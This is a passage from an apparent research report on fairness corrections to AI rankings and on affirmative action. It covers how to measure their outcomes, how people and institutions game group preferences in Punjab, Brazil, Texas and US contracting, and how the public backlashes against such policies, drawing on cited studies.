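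In the formula, income at any given moment rises in step with exposure. That may suit a shop, which can usually sell another copy of a product, but a worker who is already fully booked can't take on more jobs.

A platform that aimed at equal income would also have to decide how to respond to employers' choices. Suppose employers who look at equally good men and women hire the women 20% less often. To give women 30% of the hires in the ten-person list, the platform would have to give them about 35% of the exposure. This could make up for bias or send employers more unsuitable candidates, depending on why they hire the women less often. The hiring rate alone doesn't show the reason.

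### What to measure instead

To find out whether a correction works, a platform should compare outcomes between groups, both with and without the correction, at each step from ranking position to hires to income.

| Step | What to count | What could explain a drop for the group moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Profiles opened per appearance in a list | Employers skip the candidate on the strength of a name or photograph |
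| Contact | Messages or interviews per profile opened | Employers see the profile and prefer someone else, fairly or not |
| Hire | Hires per interview | The manager applies the same test as the ranking, or the candidate doesn't fit |
| Pay | Income per hire, and per eligible person | Extra work goes to badly paid jobs or to people who are already busy |
| Rating | Ratings, and whether the work needed redoing | The match was poor, or customers mark the group down |

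The sponsored-application experiment came close to testing this. LinkedIn reported the make-up of its lists and the change in total messages, but nothing on profiles opened, hires or pay.

A few members can receive most of a group's gain. In the ten-person list, placing the women 1st, 9th and 10th gives them 35% of the exposure, but the woman in 1st place gets 63% of that share. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a measure from welfare economics that separates inequality between groups from inequality within them. On three real datasets, they found that ranking methods with similar overall scores could have quite different problems. One method might give a whole group too little exposure, while another might concentrate exposure on a few members of each group. The method that looked fairest often changed when they gave more weight to the people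 at the bottom instead of those at the top. It would be worth checking hires and income in the same way, since a few busy workers could account for most of a group's gain.

Income is the hardest of these to measure with an ordinary experiment. A worker applies to many employers, only some of whom see the corrected list, so her monthly earnings reflect both conditions. The platform would do better to randomise whole markets, for example by correcting every search for electricians in some cities and none in others. This would also measure displacement, because the electricians who lose work are in the same city as those who gain it. The results would be noisier, though, because there are far fewer cities than searches.

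Detecting an effect on hires also takes a large sample. If 1.5% of applications lead to a hire, a platform needs about 108,000 applications in each arm of an experiment for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. For interviews, at a starting rate of 7.4%, it needs about 21,000. Both figures treat applications as independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Measuring only interviews or messages, to avoid needing so many applications, would have been enough in the sponsored-application experiment, because the extra interviews led to hires at the usual rate. But where the manager judges people much as the ranking does, a platform that did this would report a success even though no one's pay had risen.

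## How people and institutions game group preferences

Any rule that rewards membership of a group gives outsiders a reason to claim they belong. It can also lead people to move to wherever the rule treats them best, and organisations to change their ownership or selection criteria. Some of this is fraud, but a lot of it is legal, and people who start to describe themselves differently may be sincere.

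### Changing caste in colonial Punjab

The best measurement of false claims of group membership comes from a law that protected landowners, which isn't affirmative action in the usual sense. Around 1900, farmers in Punjab were losing land to moneylenders, and British officials feared a revolt in a province that supplied much of the Indian army. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1901 listed agricultural castes whose members could sell or mortgage land only to one another. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who could receive newly irrigated land in the "canal colonies", a large area of former desert.

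Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, followed 86 caste groups through the censuses from 1881 to 1921. Before the Act, the agricultural castes grew slightly more slowly than the others. Afterwards they grew faster, and the gap in growth shifted in their favour by about 8 percentage points per decade. Nothing similar happened in neighbouring states under Indian princes, where the Act didn't apply.

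Migration couldn't explain the shift, even if everyone who arrived had belonged to an agricultural caste and everyone who left had not. The agricultural castes and the other castes also had similar age structures, which rules out a large difference in births or deaths. Cassan concluded that by 1921 about 656,000 people, or 7.5% of those outside the agricultural castes, had changed their recorded caste.

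The census had no connection with the office that enforced the Act, so nobody gained land by lying to a census-taker. Cassan therefore thinks land officials faced at least this much switching. The effect was up to three times as large in districts whose residents could get canal land, which suggests that people switched more when they had more to gain. He estimates that switchers received 3.9% to 8.2% of the land the government distributed, but calls this range illustrative because the records don't show which individuals got land.

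### Why small groups are easier to swamp

A false-claim rate of 7.5% can do little damage or a great deal, depending on the size of the eligible group. If *e* is the eligible share of the population and *f* is the share of ineligible people who claim to be eligible, then:

ineligible share of claimants = *f*(1 − *e*) / [*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)]

Suppose 30 of every 100 people are eligible for a preference and all of them claim it. If 7.5% of the other 70 also claim it, that adds 5.25 false claimants, or about 15% of all claimants.

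| Eligible people per 100 | False claimants | Ineligible share of claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.75 | 7% |
| 30 | 5.25 | 15% |
| 10 | 6.75 | 40% |
| 5 | 7.1 | 59% |

In Punjab the two sets of castes were about equal in size, as in the top row, and 7% falls within Cassan's range for the land. The lower rows use the same rate of false claims by outsiders however small the group is. That rate may be too high for small groups, since members of a small community often know one another and could expose an impostor.

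False claimants can also win more than their share of places, because they often come from better-off groups and may score higher on the test that decides between claimants. If each false claimant in the 30-person example is two and a half times as likely as an eligible claimant to win a place, false claimants take 30% of the places.

### Brazil's verification committees

Brazil's racial categories are much less clearly defined than those on the Punjab government's list. The census categories include *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown), both of which qualify for racial quotas, and 47% of Brazilians called themselves *pardo* in 2019. When the University of Brasília introduced racial quotas in 2004, some applicants misrepresented their race and others came to think of themselves as Black, according to *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action*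 (Francis and Tannuri-Pianto, 2012).

Their second study, *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (2013), sorted students by skin tone. After the quotas began, the darkest fifth became more likely to call themselves *preto*, and the next-darkest fifth more likely to call themselves *pardo*. Strategic lying would probably have been most common among light-skinned students, who had been least likely to qualify. A rise in the number of people claiming a label therefore doesn't measure fraud.

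Brazilian universities mostly accepted applicants' own descriptions of their race until black student groups complained that white students were taking reserved places. *Seeing Race Like a State* (Moraes Silva, Daflon and Giraut, 2023) found 35 federal institutions with permanent committees to check undergraduates' claims, up from three in 2016. Almost all of them judged by appearance rather than ancestry, reasoning that people discriminate by what they see. Thirty-one interviewed candidates by 2020, and 24 filmed the interviews for use in appeals. Staff usually sat on the committees, often alongside students, scholars of race or activists, and 22 institutions offered members training.

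Judging race by appearance has proved awkward. One institute in Pará gave its assessors a form covering the shape of the nose, lips and skull and the colour of the gums, and critics accused it of racism. Partly in response, the federal government issued standard procedures in 2018. People who know what to say also have an advantage in interviews. An early committee accepted a light-skinned blonde woman who said she had needed to straighten her hair to get a sales job.

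*Racial Heteroidentification Committees for Admission to Federal Universities* (Batista and Figueiredo, 2020) gives figures for the first year of checks at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul. *Efeitos da Banca de Heteroidentificação Racial na Trajetória Acadêmica dos Alunos* (Santos and Silva) cites similar figures for the Federal University of Minas Gerais.

| | Rio Grande do Sul | Minas Gerais |
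|---|---|---|
| Candidates due to appear | 1,330 | 1,850 |
| Stayed away | 285 (21%) | 753 (41%) |
| Rejected, among those who came | 357 (34%) | 523 (48%) |

Some of those who stayed away had probably made false claims and feared exposure, but others may have been unsure whether they qualified. Moraes Silva and her co-authors suspect that poorer *pardo* students are especially likely to stay away because they know less about how activists and officials talk about race.

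Nobody knows how many rejections were wrong, because there is no agreed answer to check them against. Brazilians mostly agree about who is white, but much less about who is *pardo*, so the mistakes probably fall mainly on light-skinned *pardos*. The appeals committee at Rio Grande do Sul upheld only 52 of 451 appeals, but it used much the same standard as the first committee. The Brazilian Report describes two students who went to court after committees at the University of São Paulo rejected their claims to be multiracial. A judge ordered the university to reinstate one of them, though the university could still appeal.

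The number of students who took up Rio Grande do Sul's reserved places for Black students fell from 1,117 in 2017 to 436 in 2018, when the checks began, although 1,535 places were available. Batista and Figueiredo think the committee that did the checks was probably the reason. But that committee and the appeals committee approved 740 people, and 304 of them didn't enrol. Many of those 304 seem to have failed other steps, such as proving that they met the quota's other conditions.

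At the Federal University of Viçosa, Santos and Silva found that the *preto* share of new students rose from 10.6% to 13.4% after checks began, while the *pardo* share fell from 38.0% to 33.5%. One would expect this shift if a committee favoured darker-skinned candidates, but the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison. Santos and Silva had found no earlier study that isolated the effect of any Brazilian committee.

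### Moving to an easier school

People can also qualify without lying, by changing schools. Starting in 1998, after a court ruling ended affirmative action at Texas's public universities, the state guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class admission to any of those universities. A student who would just miss the top tenth at a competitive school might make it at a weaker one.

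Cullen, Long and Reback (2011), in *Jockeying for Position*, compared students' moves between 8th and 10th grade in the three years before and after the change. Among students with both a motive and an opportunity to choose strategically, as many as 25% enrolled in a different high school to improve their chances. Another version of the paper gives a figure of at least 5%, so the true rate is quite uncertain. These students typically chose their neighbourhood school over a magnet school, a more competitive public school that draws students from a wider area.

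"Jockeying for Position" found that students who chose a less competitive high school to qualify for Texas's top ten percent plan usually pushed a minority student out of the top tenth, whatever their own race. The overall loss to minority students was slight because few students had both the motive and the opportunity to choose a school this way. But the study covers only the plan's first years, and the incentive grew later, when automatic admissions came to fill more than 80% of places at the University of Texas at Austin.

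Estevan, Gall and colleagues (2017), in *The Top-Ten Way to Integrate High Schools*, proved that a plan admitting the top students from each school doesn't change who gets in if moving costs less than a place at a top university is worth. Suppose a university has two places. The two best students in the state, with scores of 95 and 90, attend the same school, and the best student at another school has 70. If the university takes the best student from each school, it admits the students with 95 and 70. But the student with 90 can move to the other school and take the second place, so the university admits the same two students it would have chosen without the plan.

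The moves could still have a benefit, because they mix students who would otherwise have attended separate schools. Estevan and her co-authors measured segregation by how well a student's school predicts their ethnicity. After 1998, segregation fell substantially in 12th grade but not in 9th grade. Students in the last two years of school also became more likely to move to schools that sent fewer people to college. This is consistent with students waiting as long as possible before leaving their friends.

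Cullen's team concluded that moves had a negligible effect on other students, but they looked only at moves up to 10th grade. They also noted that schools usually made newcomers wait before they could count towards the top tenth, which should have discouraged late moves. This makes it less certain that gaming caused the whole fall in 12th-grade segregation.

### Front companies

An outsider can also benefit from a quota by working through someone who qualifies. In Punjab, moneylenders got members of agricultural castes to take land on their behalf, and in 1908 officials reported such deals from most districts. Cassan's 7.5% doesn't include these deals, because the people involved didn't need to change caste.

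The modern equivalent is the pass-through, in which an eligible firm wins a reserved contract and an ineligible one gets much of the work or money. The US government's 8(a) programme reserves some federal contracts for small firms that officials recognise as socially and economically disadvantaged. Cohen Seglias' *SBA Conducts Full-Scale Audit of 8(a) Program* describes how a firm barred from federal contracts used an 8(a) company's status to get reserved work.

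No reliable estimate shows how common this is. In December 2025, the Small Business Administration, which runs the programme, alleged that it had become a vehicle for "rampant abuse and fraud" and demanded records from every firm (SBA (2025)). According to Executive Gov, more than 4,300 firms had to supply three years of bank, payroll and contract documents. The agency suspended over 1,000 of them (Mondaq, *SBA Suspends Over 1000 8(a) Participants After Program-Wide Audit Data Request*). In March 2026, it announced that it was starting to expel more than 620 firms for refusing to comply (SBA (2026)).

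Those 620 are about 14% of the programme, but the share that committed fraud could be higher or lower, because an honest firm may fail to produce its records and a front may have its paperwork in order. The agency's head also presented the expulsions as a way to end "DEI discrimination", so her account of how widespread the fraud was needs independent support. In *SBA Fraud Response*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Weiser (2026) accepts that fraud occurs and cites several guilty pleas, but argues for targeting particular cases instead of acting against thousands of firms at once.

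### When universities change the criteria

Institutions can respond to a ban on preferential treatment by changing what they reward. Antonovics and Backes (2014) found in *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies* that, after California's ban, University of California campuses changed the weight they gave to SAT scores, school grades and family background. This offset a substantial part of the fall in minority admission rates, though far from all of it. The applicants who lost out, whatever their race, tended to have strong academic records and well-off parents.

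For example, one applicant might have a test score of 90 and grades of 70, and another a test score of 70 and grades of 85. If the university weights the test at 60% and grades at 40%, the first applicant wins by 82 to 76. If it weights the test at 30% and grades at 70%, the second wins by 80.5 to 76. If minority applicants tend to do better on grades than on tests, the university will admit more of them with the second formula, even though race isn't part of it.

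The university openly said that diversity remained a priority. Whether it evaded the ban depends on whether the ban was meant to stop universities from using race or from trying to change the racial make-up of their classes.

New criteria could in turn change what students work on. In *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on Human Capital Accumulation* (2013), Antonovics and Backes looked for this effect but concluded that they could say very little about it. A state's average scores vary from year to year, and two earlier studies had not accounted for this variation when they found a wider racial gap in scores after the ban.

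### How people might game a corrected ranking

Research on gaming fair algorithms is mostly theoretical, so the claims here about platforms are predictions.

The simplest method is to misreport one's group. In the ten-person list where three women rank last, LinkedIn's re-ranking program moves them to 4th, 7th and 10th, and the lowest-ranked man ends up 9th. If he declares himself a woman, women appear to make up 40% of the pool, so the program places people labelled as women 3rd, 5th, 8th and 10th. He has the highest score among them and takes 3rd place, which raises his exposure by two-thirds. The three women drop to 5th, 8th and 10th and lose about 42% of the extra exposure that the correction had given them.

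Instead of asking people their gender or race, a platform can infer it from names and photographs. But people can change those too, and labelling errors may do more damage than lying. The LinkedIn auditors' labels matched human judgement 95% of the time for gender but only 72% for race. If a group is 30% of the pool and errors affect everyone equally, 95% accuracy means that 11% of the people labelled as members aren't members. At 72% accuracy, the figure is 48%, far above the 15% that Punjab's rate of false claims would produce.

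A marketplace that moves up businesses owned by women or minorities would give firms a reason to name a woman or minority as owner only on paper. Official ownership documents wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because they don't show who runs a firm or keeps the money. On a site for freelancers, someone who qualifies for the preference could rent out their account. Sellers could also list the same product twice if the platform promised every listing some exposure.

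Language models could make another kind of gaming easier. If a résumé-screening model scores people differently based on names or other signs of group membership, applicants have a reason to add whichever signs help, such as membership in a women's engineering society. An applicant could test dozens of versions on a similar model before sending one, whereas a candidate in Brazil usually faces the committee once. Employers who noticed would probably stop trusting those signs, even when they were genuine.

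People may also game information other than their group label. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) assumes that nobody can lie about their group and that the program uses group membership in training but not when it judges people. It proves that gaming can make a program designed to be fair less fair than an ordinary one. In the setting it studies, this happens exactly when the fair program is more selective than the ordinary one.

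Suppose a platform shows only candidates above a pass mark, and a mark of 60 leaves a smaller gap between groups A and B than a mark of 50. Candidates can then polish their profiles to gain up to five points.

| Pass mark | Pass rates without gaming (A, B) | Gap | Pass rates with gaming (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80%, 68% | 12 points | 85%, 75% | 10 points |
| 60 | 50%, 45% | 5 points | 70%, 50% | 20 points |

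In this invented case, many members of group A score just below 60, so the higher mark looks fairer until candidates respond to it. An engineer who tested the rule on old profiles would choose the wrong mark. Similarly, in the simulations in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that applied a fairness rule without anticipating gaming left unqualified people's incentives largely unchanged.

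Rules about how to treat individuals can also be gamed. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) argues that if a program must treat similar people alike, applicants will imitate people it has already accepted. On a hiring platform, this might produce thousands of nearly identical profiles, making it harder to tell who is suitable.

### Checking claims or tolerating some

Checking everyone catches false claims but also rejects some genuine ones. Suppose 1,000 people claim to belong to a preferred group and 150 of them don't. A check that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine ones would reject 120 false claims and 85 genuine ones. If only 50 claims were false, the same check would reject 40 false claims and 95 genuine ones. It rejects more false claims than genuine ones only when more than about 11% of claims are false. For someone who thinks a wrongful rejection is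 twice as bad as a false acceptance, the check does more good than harm only when more than 20% of claims are false.

By this measure, checking makes more sense for small groups. At Punjab's rate of false claims, a group that makes up half the population falls below the 11% threshold, and one that makes up 30% falls above it. A platform could estimate its own rate of false claims by checking a random sample before deciding whether to check everyone.

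A wrongful rejection also hurts the whole group if the place stays empty, as many reserved places at Rio Grande do Sul did. If another member of the group takes it, the rejected person suffers but the group's total doesn't fall. Under a rule like LinkedIn's, a woman whom the platform wrongly reclassified as a man would lose her boost and lower the target for all the other women.

Investigating only complaints is cheaper and affects fewer honest people, but it probably misses many false claims. In 2017, before it had a committee, Viçosa received 51 complaints and cancelled 21 enrolments. Complaints may work even less well on a platform, where users rarely know one another and can't see who has gained from a label.

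A platform can probably tolerate more false claims than a university, because each one takes a little exposure from other people in each search rather than someone's place at a school. But those losses add up over thousands of searches, and ticking a box is much easier than changing schools. The stronger response in Punjab's canal districts suggests that platforms should check labels most carefully where they bring the most money, such as in large contracts, and check an ordinary job-seeker's label only if something looks wrong.

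## Backlash from those passed over and from the public

People who think they lost a job or a university place because of a rule may vote against it, become hostile to the people it helps, or try to have it abolished. Backlash is any such hostile response that researchers can measure. It takes several forms, and something other than hostility could explain the measurements of each.

| Form | What researchers measure | What else could explain it |
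|---|---|---|
| Votes | Support for parties that might oppose the policy | Other issues in the same election |
| Violence | Attacks on members of the group | Victims report more, or police record more |
| Sabotage | Colleagues or rivals who undermine the group | The rule changes whom it pays to undermine |
| Stigma | Lower ratings for the same person | Prejudice that existed before the policy |
| Repeal | The end of the policy | A change of government, or a legal flaw |

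### Votes after India's 1990 announcement

On 7 August 1990 India's prime minister, V.P. Singh, announced that the central government would reserve jobs for "backward" castes, as the Mandal Commission had recommended about ten years earlier. Students protested across the country, and Outlook India's *UGC Regulations* counts nearly 200 attempted self-immolations and 78 deaths. The right-wing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) withdrew its support from Singh's coalition that October. The BJP had been a minor force in national politics until then, but in 1991 it became the second-largest party in parliament.

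Suryanarayan (2017), in *When do the poor vote for the right-wing and why*, tested whether the announcement had helped the BJP. If it had, the party should have gained most where Brahmans, the highest-ranked caste, had the most status to lose. Brahmans had long controlled access to schooling, so Suryanarayan measured their old dominance from the 1931 census:

Brahman dominance = Brahmans' share of literate people − Brahmans' share of the population

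If Brahmans made up 5% of an area's population but 25% of its readers, their dominance was 0.20. The median was 0.16. Suryanarayan compared dominance with the change in the BJP's vote between the state elections before and after the announcement, in 1,089 constituencies across seven states.

The BJP's vote share rose by about ten percentage points on average. It rose by a further 4.8 points for each standard deviation of Brahman dominance, or 2.1 points after adjusting for state, religion, literacy and earlier voting. Before the announcement, Brahman dominance had barely predicted the BJP's vote.

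Other upheavals occurred in the same years as the announcement. Within weeks of it, BJP leaders began a procession to demand a Hindu temple on the site of a mosque in Ayodhya, and in Broadstreet's *The persistence of identity*, Suryanarayan also lists the assassination of a former prime minister and an economic crisis. But Brahman dominance mattered less where many Muslims lived, the opposite of what we would expect if the temple campaign explained the pattern. Each additional standard deviation of dominance went with an extra 2.3 points where there were few Muslims and 0.9 where there were many.

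This is good evidence that caste status influenced where the BJP gained. It is weaker evidence of how much the announcement added overall, because the announcement applied nationwide and left no unaffected places for comparison. Brahmans also made up only 4.4% of the median constituency, so even if every one of them had switched to the BJP, more than half of the ten-point rise would have come from other people.

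A 2004 survey suggests that the division lasted. Where Brahmans had once been dominant, poor Brahmans were more likely than wealthy ones to vote for the BJP and oppose redistribution. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Politics of Dignity*, argues that high-status groups resist redistribution to protect their rank, and that low-status groups care more about representation than income-based models assume. Poor Brahmans fit that argument well, since they had little money to protect. Opponents of caste quotas could reply that a poor Brahman has good reason to object to a rule that ignores his poverty.

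### Murders and absent teachers in Indian villages

In 1993 India amended its constitution to reserve seats and leadership posts on local councils for Scheduled Castes, whom higher castes had once treated as untouchable. States held their first elections under these quotas in different years. Girard (2020), in *Stabbed in the back?*, used the differences in timing to study the quotas' effect on violence in 17 states between 1992 and 2013. Girard found that murders of Scheduled Caste members by higher-caste attackers, which Indian police count separately, rose by about 30% once the quotas began, or roughly 200 more murders a year.

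A quota might also increase recorded crime by making victims more willing to go to the police. This affects murder figures least, because killings are hard to conceal. If police had previously recorded these deaths as suicides or other murders, those counts might have fallen, but they did not. After quotas for women, by contrast, Lakshmi Iyer and her co-authors found that reported rapes rose but murders of women did not, which suggests women had become more willing to report crimes.

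Girard's results are less clear on whether the violence faded. She calls the backlash transitory in a column about the study, but the paper's estimates imply that murders would start to fall only 18 years after the quotas began. For the 11 states that introduced quotas in 1995 or later, that would be 2013 at the earliest, the last year of her data.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Girard's estimate. When she allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimated rise was 23% and no longer statistically significant. Iyer's team had found no effect of caste quotas on these murders in 11 states. Girard's estimate changed considerably when she added two more states, though it didn't depend on any single one.

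Old (2020), in *Mandated Political Representation and Low-Level Conflict*, found less conflict (protests and political violence) in state constituencies whose seat was reserved for a Scheduled Caste politician than in very similar constituencies that narrowly missed the cut-off for reservation. The village results were unclear, but they ruled out a large effect in either direction. Old's explanation is that state politicians need votes from other castes to win another term, whereas village headships rotate between groups, so a village head can seldom stand again.

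Both findings could be right. Old compared reserved places with unreserved ones while the quota system was already running, so that comparison would miss any anger the system caused everywhere. Girard found that the number of reserved seats made no difference once the system existed. But she also found signs of tension specific to reserved villages, where higher-caste households in a 2011 survey reported more caste conflict and were somewhat more likely to admit to practising untouchability.

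Some people resist more quietly, by withdrawing effort. Hoff and Pandey (2026), in *Caste in Stone*, describe unannounced visits to public primary schools in Uttar Pradesh between 2002 and 2004. Where the village head had to belong to a Scheduled Caste, teachers' attendance was 44% lower, they spent 48% less time teaching, and pupils scored 38% lower on a basic test. Teachers from higher and middle castes accounted for the whole decline. In districts with a history of exploitation by landlords, teaching was already so poor that reserving the post made no difference.

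Another team visited 120 groups of villages in one district in 2023. The odds of finding a teacher at work were 57% lower in reserved villages than in others, so this behaviour doesn't seem to have disappeared in twenty years. But pupils' test scores were the same, health workers made far more prenatal visits in reserved villages, and infant mortality there was less than half as high. The same quota seems to have led some public servants to work less and others to work harder.

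Hoff and Pandey argue that affirmative action "goes too far" when it gives people a position that others can't imagine them holding. Villagers could compare a woman leader with a mother who runs a household, and men who rated their first woman leader badly rated their second as highly as a male leader. But a Scheduled Caste leader broke the rule that nobody gives orders to someone of a higher caste. This would explain why attitudes towards women changed more than attitudes towards Scheduled Castes. However, the main sign that a policy has gone too far is backlash, so the theory doesn't yet help much in predicting backlash.

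### How others see beneficiaries, and how they see themselves

Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz's *The Stigma of Affirmative Action* combines studies of the stigma that Justice Clarence Thomas and other critics blame on preferential treatment. Most were experiments in which participants judged an employee, or their own work, with or without an affirmative action plan in place.

| Effect of a plan on | Studies | Average correlation |
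|---|---|---|
| Others' view of the person's competence | 20 | −0.27 |
| Others' view of the person's warmth | 5 | −0.28 |
| Others' rating of the person's performance | 13 | −0.23 |
| The person's view of their own competence | 13 | −0.22 |
| The person's mood | 9 | −0.28 |
| The person's measured performance | 6 | −0.19 |

If half the participants hear about a plan, a correlation of −0.27 means that they rate competence a little over half a standard deviation lower than the other half do. A participant who hadn't heard about the plan would give a higher rating than one who had about 65% of the time. Leslie and colleagues propose that people take the extra help as a sign that the group needs it, and that they dislike the group more because the plan makes its members stronger rivals. Both seem to lower performance ratings.

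The researchers list 23 studies of how others react, 20 of which took place in laboratories, where participants knew little about the person they were judging. Colleagues who see someone's work for years know much more, so they probably stigmatize that person less. An employer who spends a few seconds on a profile is more like the laboratory participants.

Deshpande, Gille and colleagues (2026), in *Merit, Identity, and Redistribution*, tried to separate dislike of preferential treatment from prejudice against the people who receive it. Indian university students judged the competence of test-takers and divided money among them. Some test-takers had benefited from a caste-based rule and others from an income-based one. The students thought beneficiaries from Scheduled Castes and Tribes were less competent than other beneficiaries, even under the income-based rule. Changing the rule therefore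 didn't remove the stigma, which was partly about caste.

Despite this view, the evaluators paid caste-based beneficiaries no less than their perceived competence would suggest, and if anything more, especially those with low incomes. Under the income-based rule, payments followed perceived competence more closely. Low ratings therefore don't prove that people will act on them, though these students were sharing out an experimenter's money and had little to lose by being generous.

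### Sabotage and missing job offers in experiments

Leibbrandt, Wang and Foo (2015), in *Gender Quotas, Competitions, and Peer Review*, had 100 women and 100 men compete at adding up numbers in groups of two women and two men. Two people in each group won, and in some groups a quota required at least one winner to be a woman. In one round, group members marked one another's answers and could cheat by under-reporting scores. They under-reported men's scores more than women's when there was no quota, but with a quota they under-reported women's scores more than six times as much as men's.

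The change came from women, who mostly under-reported each other's scores, while men under-reported women and men equally. Women may have targeted each other because this was the easier way to win. Suppose the men score 14 and 13 and the women 12 and 10. Under the quota, the man with 14 and the woman with 12 win. The woman with 10 can win if the other woman is marked below her, whereas targeting the men would work only if both were marked below her. The sabotage may therefore have been a response to the prize rule and not to resentment. It still did harm, because the quota no longer encouraged women to compete when other participants could under-report their scores.

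González and Martínez-Marquina (2026), in *The Backlash of Gender Quotas*, looked instead for a reaction from employers. Participants playing recruiters divided $7 between two candidates after seeing their scores on the first half of a quiz. The recruiters earned money from the second-half scores of those they hired. Some also had to hire a third candidate, a woman, for $5 that the researchers added to their budget. They still had $7 to divide between the same two candidates, so the requirement gave them no financial reason to treat the woman in that pair differently.

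Many recruiters still penalised women when a quota required them to hire one. In the first decision, the gap between the offers to the man and the woman rose from $2.49 to $3.08, and the share of recruiters who offered the woman nothing rose from 11.9% to 23.1%. This happened only when the woman had scored lower than the man. When the compulsory hire was a man, recruiters did not penalise other men. Over all the decisions, the other offers women lost cancelled 36% of what they should have gained from the quota. When recruiters had to compete for candidates, the loss fell to 9%.

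The backlash was strongest among recruiters who supported diversity policies. Without the quota they hired women more often than other recruiters did, and with it they hired them less often. González and Martínez-Marquina suggest that people who would have helped voluntarily stop when they are required to. This also harms women, but it isn't hostility in the ordinary sense. Recruiters who believed that men perform better and favoured choosing on merit held other women to a higher standard, especially when the scores they saw were unreliable.

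Evidence from real hiring is also ambiguous. Stockholm University's *Study Reveals Gender Quotas in Academic Hiring May Hinder Women's Chances* describes research by Pierre Deschamps on academic hiring committees that had to include more women. Women's chances seem to have fallen mainly where a man headed the committee. Deschamps doubts that backlash fully explains this, because men have reacted similarly to the presence of more women even without a quota. The men may, for example, have expected the women to favour other women and adjusted their own votes.

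### Repeal in the United States and India

President Donald Trump revoked the order on federal contractors in January 2025. According to SHRM, the American association for human resources managers, this ended annual affirmative action plans for race and sex, the related checks on hiring and pay, and the government's power to audit them. Trump also told the enforcement office to stop "promoting 'diversity'" and encouraging contractors to balance their workforces by race or sex. The ban on discrimination stayed in force, as did contractors' duties towards veterans and disabled people.

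The lawyers SHRM interviewed read the change differently. Joshua Roffman said most of these plans were really equal-opportunity plans, and that the law had always forbidden employers to choose staff by race or sex. David Goldstein thought Trump might have meant preferential treatment when he used the term "affirmative action." Someone who agrees with Roffman could say the revocation removed a duty to check for unfairness. An opponent of the revoked order could answer that its hiring goals put pressure on employers to use race even though the law forbade it.

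One president's decision to revoke the order is weak evidence of public opinion. Californians' 1996 vote to ban preferential treatment is better evidence because it measured opposition directly. But the revocation does show that a policy can provoke its opponents even when it has little effect. Amano-Patiño and her co-authors had found that the order no longer raised the Black share of employees at firms that came under it after 2001.

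The recent dispute in India was over rules against discrimination, not quotas. The University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities, proposed the rules in 2025–26 to protect lower castes, women, disabled people and religious minorities. Upper-caste students and staff protested that the rules would lead to false complaints and amount to reverse discrimination. In 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the rules before they took effect. The protests were much smaller than those of 1990, which failed to stop the job quotas.

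Outlook India, which sides with the rules' supporters, calls the false cases imaginary and points out that upper castes remain in a strong position. About 38% of the university teaching posts reserved for lower castes and tribes are vacant, compared with 15% of general posts. The Wire's *How the equity regulations exposed the myth of the casteless general category* argues that upper-caste people see themselves as having no caste, so they attribute their own success to merit and that of reserved-category students to quotas.

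Those arguments don't settle whether innocent people would have faced complaints. Shivanand Tiwari, a former minister in Bihar, asked how there could be thousands of fake cases when the government itself ran the regulator, but a government-run body can still have poor safeguards for the accused. The court's decision isn't clear evidence of backlash either, because judges can suspend a badly drafted rule whatever they think of its aims.

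### What makes a backlash larger

Backlash seems to depend a great deal on how visible the policy is. The BJP's gains followed an announcement, and in Girard's data, murders rose in the first year of the quotas, before the new leaders could have changed much. She also cites a 2018 laboratory experiment by Banerjee and others in which players retaliated only if they discovered that affirmative action had made them lose.

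People can also blame a visible rule for losses it didn't cause. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 100 of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group that would normally win four places. Reserving ten places for the group takes six places from other applicants. But 810 of the other applicants get no place, and any of them may think the quota is the reason, although at least 804 of them would have been rejected without it.

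Backlash does not seem to depend heavily on the number of places at stake. Girard did not find more murders in states that reserved more seats, and the Indian university rules drew a backlash although they reserved none. A visible difference in quality did increase backlash in González and Martínez-Marquina's experiment, where recruiters penalised other women more if the woman they had to hire had done badly on the quiz.

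Backlash also depends on who loses. Brahmans were few, but they had status to defend and a long-standing place in the universities and the civil service. People who each lose a little and don't know one another are less likely to organise. Even so, someone with low income and high social rank may react more strongly than a rich person who loses the same job.

The reaction also depends on whether people accept the reason for the rule. Girard cites laboratory evidence that the effects of affirmative action vary with how acceptable people find its way of choosing beneficiaries. The different results of caste and gender quotas in Indian villages also suggest this. But Deshpande and colleagues found that stigma persisted under an income-based rule, so a more acceptable reason may calm the people who lose without improving how they see those who gain.

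### When users can't see the correction

None of this evidence comes from rankings, so people's reactions to a re-ranking must be inferred. Most users of a re-ranked list see only the result. A man moved from second to third in a recruiter's search never sees the list, and the recruiter doesn't know that another order existed.

Corrected AI rankings may provoke less backlash than affirmative action because the correction can go unnoticed. If it does, the people moved down can't resent it, employers can't discount the candidates moved up, and women who benefit have no reason to doubt their own ability. The correction also doesn't require employers to hire anyone, so it is unlikely to put off people who would have helped voluntarily. LinkedIn's gender re-ranking hardly changed how many messages recruiters sent, so recruiters at least didn't quickly abandon the product.

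This protection would vary between platforms. Job applicants rarely know where they rank, but an online seller can check its position every day and may notice a drop within hours. Sellers also resemble an organised interest group more than job applicants do. A correction that goes unnoticed on a hiring site might therefore cause a dispute on a shopping site.

The opposite prediction is that secrecy makes the reaction worse when people find out, because they may object to the concealment as well as the correction. Since no one can tell which searches the correction affected, everyone who has ranked low has a reason to blame it. The platform has never explained the correction's purpose, so people will probably hear the first explanation from its critics. People could then doubt every woman on the site, including those who would have ranked first anyway.

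People will quite likely find out in the long run that a ranking has been corrected. Outside researchers can audit it, employees can talk, and a court can order the company to hand over documents. Users may also work it out from odd results, as they did with Google's image generator.

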